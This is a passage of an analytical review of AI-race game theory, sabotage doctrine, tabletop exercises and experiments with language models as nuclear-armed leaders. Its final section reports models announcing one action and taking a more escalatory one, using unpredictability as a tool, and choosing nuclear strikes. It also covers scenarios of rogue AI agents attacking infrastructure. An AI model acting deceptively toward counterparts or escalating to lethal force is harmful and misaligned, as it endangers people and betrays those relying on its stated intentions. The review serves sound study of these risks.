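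Two of the seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. A third, Leonard Dung, had already joined Hellrigel-Holderbaum in arguing against racing. These connections matter little to the thresholds, because anyone can check the algebra, but they matter more to the paper's claim that perceptions of C are rising and that a moratorium may be closer than people assume. The evidence for that claim is open letters, polls (including the institute's own) and the creation of government safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but they do not establish that C is above 1.59 for any government.

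### Where the models disagree

Katzke and Futerman start from a premise of those who want to race, that superintelligence could overpower a nuclear-armed state. If so, trying to build it might provoke a war, losing control of it would threaten the builder's survival, and whoever controlled it could overrule a democracy at home. They conclude that a rational state should prefer mutual restraint to winning alone.

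This is a good reply to anyone who expects superintelligence to be overwhelmingly powerful but gives little thought to its other consequences. But the numbers in the table only illustrate Katzke and Futerman's conclusion and don't establish it. A president who thought all three dangers very unlikely could still rank winning alone first. In one of their own examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If Washington considers those two outcomes equally bad, it builds superintelligence.

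Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, leave open which game the countries are playing. The first country to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. A country that develops AGI carefully while its rival accelerates has a probability x, below one half, of getting there first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. They face a prisoner's dilemma if

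(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a trust game, which the report calls a coordination game, if c is the larger. Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2 and x is 0.3. The left-hand side is then 1.6, so a shared cost of 1 gives a prisoner's dilemma and a shared cost of 2 gives a trust game.

In the RAND model, a race in which both countries accelerate remains stable however large the loss c becomes. Once one country accelerates, both suffer the full loss, and the other loses nothing more by accelerating too. The model therefore has no equivalent of Safe Harmony.

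Tan (2025) takes this reasoning further in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In a race already under way, Tan argues, a catastrophe would hit both countries whichever of them caused it, so the harm cancels out when each decides whether to deploy first. Greater potential harm therefore deters neither country and only enlarges what Tan calls the "suicide region", in which countries rationally deploy a system they expect to do more harm than good.

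The cancellation works only if a country's own restraint doesn't affect the risk. In the example from Roussel and colleagues, restraint lowers the risk slightly when the rival races and removes it entirely when the rival pauses. Tan assumes that the rival will accelerate, while the RAND model does not. Tan is right that fear of catastrophe alone may not stop a race that nobody expects to end, and proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the winner's gains. Sharing the gains would have much the same effect as lowering W, but liability seems harder to apply to a government.

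In a second version of the RAND model, cooperation becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, at least when the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. In the example with a shared cost of 1, the temptation to accelerate exceeds the cost by 0.6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, two careful countries will both stay careful as long as each earns about 0.07 more per round from ordinary AI that way than by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be 0.6. Cooperation may be hard even when AGI is far off, because a company that releases better models sooner usually earns more.

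### How much verification a pause needs

In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, inspections alone are useless because each country wants to cheat even when it knows the other is honest. If the game is repeated, each country can threaten to punish cheating by resuming the race, but it must be able to detect the cheating. In a trust game, inspections help more directly, by giving each side a reason to believe the other has paused.

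Assurances that a rival will pause need not be perfect. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a country should pause if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The threshold is higher in Roussel and colleagues' worked example, at about 79% when C is 2, 48% when C is 3 and 20% when C is 5. The worse a catastrophe looks, the less confident each side needs to be that the other will pause.

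Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, ask when a country would break an agreement that is already in force. The agreement they have in mind relies on AI chips with built-in devices that can report or restrict how people use them. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, the agreement is stable when

(value of winning) × (1 − risk of catastrophe) × (cheat's chance of winning) < 1.

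If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as a pause, and an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a country gains by cheating only if its chance of winning is at least 74%. Fast detection would keep that chance close to 50% for evenly matched countries. If winning is worth twice as much as a pause, however, a 56% chance is enough. Aarne and Petrie also treat losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe, and acknowledge that a more realistic assumption could make cheating more tempting.

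Speed of detection is also central to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two firms that can each stop racing for good. If each sees at once when the other stops, both stop before the danger passes a certain point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and follow. Both may race until disaster strikes if they learn of a stop too slowly, or if each thinks its rival is too likely to be the kind that never stops. But faster detection can backfire by tempting each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

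This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' model, though the two may seem to conflict, because they deal with different kinds of information. Learning that a rival is close behind can make a leader reckless, whereas learning that the rival has stopped can make it safe for the leader to stop too. But an inspector who checks whether a laboratory has stopped may also find out how far its work had got. Katzke and Futerman discuss a similar problem, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman see as the main obstacle to arms control: inspections must reveal enough to catch cheats without exposing a country's other military secrets.

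Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that states could solve this verification problem for superintelligence, because the necessary data centres would be too big to hide. They admit that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make verification harder. Seeing a data centre also doesn't reveal what its chips are doing.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a country as one person with one set of aims. In reality, a president might want a pause while companies lobby against it, and the next president might cancel it. American companies would also still compete with one another if China stopped racing.

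The models from RAND and from Roussel and colleagues also assume that both sides judge the risks alike. If two equal states in the worked example had different values of C, one 3 and the other 1, the less worried state would race whatever the other did, and the more worried one would then do better by racing too. Convincing only one government of the danger would therefore not be enough, unless it became so worried that it would pause alone.

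Real governments and companies have more than two choices. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum while safety research advances steadily. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves, meaning that a leader that gets too far ahead of safety research waits for it, or for its rival, to catch up. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, both are stable when it is intermediate, and only pacing is stable when it is high. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest models, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival can respond. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a one-shot game between the United States and China in which the stable outcome is for each to sabotage the other.

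A pause also needs a practical form and, in most proposals, an end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a cap on the computing power used to train a model, and points out that AI would keep improving under it through better data and algorithms. A fixed end date would be easy to verify, but companies that expected the cap to lapse could spend the final months preparing to race. Finke nevertheless recommends a fixed period, after which a new international organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the cap. In extraordinary circumstances a country could withdraw at four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built. This would let the country respond if an outsider began to catch up, but would leave the other members only four months to prepare for a new race.

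## Whether rivals would sabotage or attack an AI project

A country that fears losing a race to superintelligence can speed up, propose a pause, or attack its rival's project. The best-known plan for keeping the peace under that threat is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (March 2025) set out in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They predicted that great powers would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and hoped that the prospect of sabotage would discourage such bids.

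### How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would work

A state that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence has a strong reason to act before the project finishes. The rival may gain a decisive strategic advantage if it keeps control of what it builds, and if it loses control, the result may kill people everywhere. A companion article in TIME, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, puts Americans in this position with a scenario in which Beijing has overtaken their laboratories and is about to build an AI that can repeatedly improve itself.

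The clearest trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems design the next generation of AI without human researchers. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, distinguishes this from AI that only helps people do research.

A state would respond in stages, beginning with espionage to find out what its rival was doing. Covert sabotage of training runs would come next, followed by open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with milder measures gives the rival a chance to back down and shows the attacker whether those measures are enough. Hendrycks and Khoja think states could do all this today, because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful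 state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Deterrence of this kind works only against states, because terrorist groups have no data centres to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore combine it with nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. Rival governments have a common interest in this, much as Washington and Moscow both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The third part of their strategy is competitiveness, in which each country keeps its economy and armed forces strong while deterrence holds, for instance by making more of its own chips. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer this combination to a moratorium, which they doubt armed forces would respect, and to a Manhattan Project for AI, which they expect would provoke sabotage.

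Nonproliferation and deterrence partly conflict, because nonproliferation requires companies to guard their models against thieves, while deterrence requires that foreign spies can still see what those companies are doing. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that anyone who wants MAIM to work should stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity and put data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. An American politician would have trouble explaining the limit on cybersecurity to voters.

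### Where the comparison with nuclear deterrence breaks down

The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower knew that enough of the other's nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy it. The threat then was retaliation, whereas under MAIM it is a first strike. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks this reverses the logic of the Cold War. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two differ, and compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

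Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence reliable. They judge that MAIM fails four of them and might fail the other three. Two of the seven, knowing who attacked and being able to retaliate, matter less than Wildeford and Delaney suggest. As Hendrycks and Khoja reply, MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, and the risk of sabotage can deter a government even if it would never learn who was responsible. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want to use early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, and anonymous attacks are a poor way to do that because a company whose training runs keep failing may just look for bugs.

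Detection is a more serious problem. Satellites and radar can pick up a missile launch within minutes, but nothing comparable reveals how capable a model is. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out that developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at, say, finding flaws in software, and that models keep gaining abilities after their main training. Jason Ross Arnold makes a similar case in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Hendrycks and Khoja answer that bad information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that intelligence agencies will spy on AI projects anyway.

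Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected states to win inspections by threatening sabotage. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't see, but it would get inspections only if the threat had already worked. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress was very rough even with the company's cooperation, which suggests that inspectors would also struggle to measure a rival's progress.

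The two sides would also have to agree on a red line. But a company can automate its research a little at a time, so that no single step seems to justify an attack. There is also no separate kind of model to forbid, since a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can tolerate vagueness. They point out that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. The example favors their argument, because a rival can easily leave the grid alone. AI companies, however, move closer to automated research every month for commercial reasons, and their government would have to guess when to stop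 them if the line were vague.

Abecassis also fears that a recursion could finish within days or weeks, before anyone could respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, when advanced chips are made or gathered in large data centres. These activities are easier to monitor, but stopping them would delay useful AI as well as dangerous AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, proposed something similar in 2023, an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air.

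Sabotage might not stop a project. Deterrence theorists distinguish *denial*, which makes a forbidden act likely to fail, from *punishment*, which threatens harm in return even if the act succeeds. Sabotaging a training run is a form of denial, but Abecassis doubts it would be very effective, because developers can go back to the last good copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the crisis exercises Abecassis had seen, sabotage slowed AI projects but never halted them. Michael Mazarr summarises a commentary on MAIM that he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, his fellow researchers at RAND. They think neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

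Rehman and colleagues also point out that a country that halts its own project gives up about as much as one that loses its project to sabotage, so it may as well try. If a project costs $1 trillion and sabotage has a 90% chance of stopping it, the project is still worth attempting for any government that values dominance at more than $10 trillion, about a third of annual American GDP. Deterring such a government would require punishment, which would increase the risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even against a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and would reveal its intentions if it ignored repeated warnings. They are probably right, but delaying a rival and learning its intentions is a more modest aim than preventing a bid for dominance.

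A state that could stop a rival's project might still not dare to. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same vague nuclear threat as a successful deterrent, and if it protects American power stations from China, it probably protects American data centres too. A missile strike would be even more dangerous because, according to Delaney, China doesn't seem able to launch a long-range strike that Washington would know was non-nuclear.

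Rehman and colleagues also object that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say those words better describe the pursuit of total dominance, and that sabotage could count as self-defence. They expect norms to change as governments understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But someone would have to attack before the norm had changed, and the precedents aren't encouraging. Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but none of those three countries had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before the first Chinese test in 1964, but decided against it.

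The RAND critics' most serious objection is that MAIM would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each government would watch the other's research with near paranoia and be tempted to strike early, because a rival that reached superintelligence first could block the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race itself for this danger and think agreed steps of escalation would reduce it. Agreed steps would surely be safer than improvised ones, but the critics are right that a doctrine of striking first gives both sides another reason to hurry.

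Delaney later put rough numbers on the argument, starting with a 70% chance that China would expect a near-total loss of power if only the United States had superintelligence. Given that, there is a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%, which Delaney treats as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. But on Delaney's own definitions, the first two steps already imply such a delay, and their combined chance is 42%. The 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down, which leaves about a 17% chance that China does serious damage and the United States refuses to back down.

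### Preventive war and Taiwan

A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. In a 2025 RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask when AGI might lead to one. The pressure to attack depends on how the balance of power seems likely to shift, how well the available kinds of attack would work, what the attacker would lose by using them, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. It is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect these to come quickly and last.

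The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, covers three scenarios and finds war unlikely in all of them, but more likely when a state attacks to keep a monopoly on AGI than when it attacks to prevent one. This fits poorly with MAIM, which is mainly about laggards attacking leaders. One likely reason is that a leader would already know what AGI was worth and could use it in the attack, whereas a laggard would have to risk war with a stronger enemy on the basis of a forecast. The American nuclear monopoly is a partial precedent. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons, but the United States let the Soviet Union build them.

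The newsletter Import AI concludes from the RAND work that explaining to leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack. But in the game-theory models, leaders who fear an uncontrolled superintelligence have more reason to pause, while those who mostly believe AI would provide a decisive advantage have more reason to strike.

Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt that anyone would start a war over AI. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which is bad for safety but makes preventive war less likely. Cyberattacks might not work. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless research. The first reason is weaker now that forecasts of automated AI research have reached military readers.

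One reason for worry is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. A government might take the same risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, particularly if it could see an intelligence explosion under way. Covert sabotage is also dangerous because a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that cyberattacks had already crippled some of its systems, so that both sides expected to win.

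Taiwan increases the risk of conflict because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and Beijing claims the island as its own. Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. Export controls may add to the danger, because if China can't buy the best Taiwanese chips, it loses less when a war stops the factories. Delaney adds that once fighting over Taiwan had begun, attacks on data centres in the United States would seem less far-fetched.

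Closing Taiwan's chip factories would be a slow way to stop an American project that was nearly finished. The chips already in data centres would keep working, and better algorithms would let them do more, so progress would slow considerably but not stop. After fighting a war over Taiwan, China might still have to attack the data centres.

Russia may have a stronger motive than China to attack rivals' AI projects, because it has little hope of competing in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might even prefer open war if it could neither disrupt those projects nor steal its rivals' best models. An understanding between the United States and China about when sabotage was justified would not reassure Russia.

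### Riding out the transition

Nuclear planners say that a force can "ride out" an attack if enough of it would survive to respond. A government with such a force doesn't have to launch its missiles on a warning that may be false. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a RAND paper published in April, applies this idea to AI. Mueller was one of the three RAND critics of MAIM. The strategy aims to get the United States through the arrival of AGI without disaster, whatever course the technology takes, rather than to win the race or slow it. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new weapons AI might give its adversaries. It would then have less reason to attack at the first sign of a foreign breakthrough, and its rivals would have less to gain from attacking it.

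Mazarr proposes something similar, called "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch foreign AI closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare the whole of society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others, so no single moment would let one country take over. On this view, the more likely danger is a series of smaller shocks, such as a terrorist's engineered virus or an attack on a power grid, and bombing a rival's data centres would do little to prevent them.

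If Mazarr is wrong about the pace, resilience may not be enough. A country whose rival went through an intelligence explosion in a few months could find its defences out of date before it had finished building them. To build resilience, Mazarr would conceal and disperse parts of the American AI industry, but this would hinder the inspections that a moratorium requires. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that protecting AI projects against sabotage can look like a drastic escalation, because a country seeking dominance would also want a project that nobody could stop.

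This objection applies much more to data centres than to hospitals, water supplies and power grids. Protecting those services would help a country survive losing the race without helping it win. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, it would lower the winner's advantage, so a catastrophe would not have to be as severe for pausing to become the better choice.

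## Simulated crises with officials and with language models

No government has yet had to decide how to respond to a rival that seemed close to superintelligence, so researchers have simulated such decisions, first with people playing ministers and more recently with language models playing heads of state. The players make real choices, but the researchers write the scenario and often assume the very point in dispute.

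### A National Security Council for the day after AGI

In RAND's "Day After AGI" tabletop exercises, participants role-play the response to an invented crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Ten to sixteen people spend two hours as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. A facilitator plays the national security advisor. An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss their options and recommend one to the president. The crisis then gets worse or takes an unexpected turn, and the players discuss it and make a recommendation again. Notetakers record the discussion, and analysts compare the notes from several sessions.

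The players need no preparation, so RAND can repeat a scenario with many groups. RAND's Rich Girven reported in October 2025 that the team had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios in a year, with 13 to 14 people a session and more than 1,400 player-hours in all. RAND's web page for the *"Day After" AGI Games* lists the total as in the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to a race. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has reached what it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

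Players who worried mainly about falling behind China wanted to hold back the Chinese programme or speed up the American one, while those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an entente with Beijing. To speed up American work, players often proposed investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and some options gave laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. Players who thought the first AGI would bring a lasting advantage wanted the most aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

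In the terms of Roussel and colleagues' model, one camp assigned a high value to the winner's advantage and the other to the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence. People with the same briefing and job can therefore reach opposite conclusions without either side making a mistake. The published takeaways don't give the size of each camp, so they are poor evidence of which would prevail in a real meeting.

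These exercises are not evidence that China is racing, because the scenario tells the players that it is, a claim Rendall and colleagues doubt. The players did question whether China could reach AGI in a year and whether the American company had done so, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. Running the same exercise with intelligence that turns out to be wrong, as American fears of a German atomic bomb did, would be useful.

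### Who did it, and who was in the room

Smith and colleagues' Robot Insurgency scenario does not involve a race, but it shows how much policy towards China can depend on who carried out an attack. In the scenario, a cyberattack by an unknown party takes over vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Players said that if China was responsible, the attack was an act of war and the United States should move to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. They wanted China in a coalition if terrorists were responsible, and wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks if a rogue AI agent was responsible.

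The players badly wanted to know who was behind the attack, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. In the second turn they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out, and all four groups then saw cooperation with China as vital. Their initial uncertainty points to a difficulty for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because a victim of covert sabotage would be just as unsure whom to blame.

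Of the 50 people who played the simulated National Security Council in Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. One session had nine junior analysts among its twelve players, while another consisted entirely of current and former officials. Smith and colleagues pool the notes from all four sessions, so readers can't tell whether officials and analysts chose differently. RAND also looked for players who worked on AI or had shown an interest in it, so they were probably more willing than an ordinary cabinet to believe that an AI had gone rogue. Some of the funding came from donors who also support work on catastrophic AI risk, including Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, though RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings.

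None of this matters much if the purpose is, as Girven puts it, "not prediction but preparedness". A junior analyst is as able as a former deputy secretary to notice that nobody has a list of which power stations to disconnect first. The Robot Insurgency players wanted faster ways to analyse a hostile AI, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and communications that an intruder had not already compromised. Even for this purpose, the exercises have a weakness, because a group that spends two hours on one crisis will naturally ask for whatever would have helped in that crisis, and may give little thought to the cost or to the dozens of other crises it could prepare for.

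In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on a larger set of ten sessions with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people most likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would be useful no matter who was ahead in AI.

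*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in each of which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals carry out large-scale cyberattacks using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model whose developer the government has publicly backed and funded. In the second turn, a rival releases an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, with few safeguards. The government, which can put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, has no similar leverage over the new model.

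Here the pressure came from industrial competition. Acting against the developer meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a company that the government had called a strategic asset. The officials also spent time debating whether they were in a national crisis, and asked for thresholds to be agreed in advance. They disagreed about whether to share intelligence on the threat only with trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries.

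Officials on both sides of the Atlantic found they depended on companies for basic facts. In Two Moonshots, the American government must judge a firm's claim to have built AGI while the firm is asking for help. In the FlowGPT scenario, ministers have only the developer's account of the model's risks. The finding doesn't depend much on any one story's details, and it fits METR's experience with Anthropic.

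### Four years of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising, an older game, simulates an AI race from start to finish. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Typically two teams play governments, such as China and the United States, and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses two policies and divides up its research effort without knowing the other teams' choices, and it can keep its own secret. A facilitator then decides what happens.

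In the game, companies stressed safety when talking to governments and often neglected it in private. They usually sided with their own country, so the game became a contest between two blocs. The losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying "radically transformative AI", the most advanced level in the game. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate, but agreements were hard to reach and deception was common.

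Other patterns in the games count against the idea that the first country to reach the top level of AI would dominate. Teams often reached that level at about the same time, partly because the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. Disruptions to chip supplies, sometimes caused by fighting over Taiwan, slowed AI progress but did not stop it.

It is unclear how reliable these patterns are. The three facilitators acknowledge that they designed the game, ran it, decided the results of the players' moves and then helped write the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so their report that losing blocs "often" turned to force relies largely on memory. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) repeats the claim with "sometimes" in place of "often".

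The players were also unusual. In at least 25 of the games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members see AI as a threat to human survival. Twenty-one games were held in Britain, seven in the United States and eight entirely online, and none is listed as held in China. The facilitators found that China was "generally more consistent and rational" than the United States about reducing risk in the games, but this probably reflects the players' ideas about Chinese leaders more than those leaders' actual behavior.

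After running the simulations, the facilitators were more worried that a race could lead to direct military conflict. They were also more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement guaranteed the autonomy of Western states. They may be right, but they decided what happened in the simulations, so the lessons they drew partly reflect their own judgement.

Some newer games have both human and AI players. In *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, an AI agent played China against a human American team. The two sides competed for control of ten parts of the American transport system, five traditional targets such as ports and five connected with AI. The Americans spread their defences across both kinds, while the agent concentrated its first attacks on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days.

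American lawmakers faced similar AI-related attacks in a Taiwan war game in July 2026. According to Defense One (2026), reporters had to leave the room so that lawmakers and their staff could take part more candidly. Candour makes a game more realistic, but excluding reporters leaves outsiders with only the organisers' account of what happened.

### Language models as heads of state

In 2024, researchers began publishing experiments in which language models make the decisions in a military crisis. Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented nations. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national-security experts the same US–China crisis. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and gave different answers when details of the scenario changed.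 Few later studies include people for comparison.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play long games against each other. The models played two nuclear-armed leaders loosely based on the American and Soviet leaders of around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In every turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's move, announces what it intends to do and then chooses an action, which may be quite different from the one it announced. Both sides act at once, choosing from 30 actions on a ladder adapted from the strategist Herman Kahn, which runs from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scores the actions from −95 to 1,000 but gives the models only verbal descriptions. An action at the nuclear level has a 5–15% chance of an accident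 that moves it up one to three rungs, and only the side that suffers the accident knows the escalation was accidental.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself. The table shows how many times each model reached each level.

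| | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. In both cases where it reached that level, it had chosen a less severe action, which an accident then escalated. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in a scenario about fear of a first strike.

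The models also differed in how they played. While the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced, but once the crisis turned nuclear, it went further than it had said it would. Gemini was unpredictable throughout and described its unpredictability as a tool. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost all four it played against other models. When there was a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six games out of eight. The deadlines came with different stories, which may explain some of the change.

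The models could choose from 30 actions, eight of which involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender. No model took any of those eight in about 650 choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo, the strong norm against using nuclear weapons that has held since 1945, did not restrain the models. The game's rules make this less surprising. Whichever side escalates further in a turn gains territory in proportion to the difference, subject to some limits on strategic threats, and a side that gains enough territory wins outright. The models could see from earlier turns that escalation gained territory. The rules include no voters, allies or civilian deaths that might make a leader regret winning. A model that used a tactical nuclear weapon may have lacked a taboo, or it may have been responding to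 these incentives.

The simulation's rules give the upper hand, by design, to the side more willing to escalate. GPT-5.2's defeats therefore don't support Kahn's theory that this side gains the upper hand, although Payne argues that they do. The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines is more informative, because the same basic rules applied with and without a deadline.

Twenty-one games are also too few to show that a model will never do something. If Claude had a 15% chance of starting an all-out nuclear war in each game, it would still get through 14 games without starting one about 10% of the time. Payne accepts that the sample is small.

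### One model, three answers

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, instead asked models a great many very simple questions. The team, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts, and put each prompt to eight models five times. In the 76 escalation scenarios, a model advises a country to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

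Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to these questions, and nuclear threats in 8–22%. A model's behaviour in a crisis poorly predicted its behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found almost the opposite of that restraint. In the experiment, a model advises a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a ten-round game against a country that has no nuclear weapons and can't retaliate. A nuclear strike always wins and carries no risk. Five of the nine models launched in most runs under every condition, even when their country was already certain to win.

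GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments. It almost never recommended using nuclear weapons in Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, used them in 9 of its 14 turns as a leader in Payne's games, and launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs under every condition. The model escalated more when escalation was the way to win, which partly explains the differences. No single rate of nuclear use fits all three results, and a newspaper that reported only one of the experiments would badly mislead its readers.

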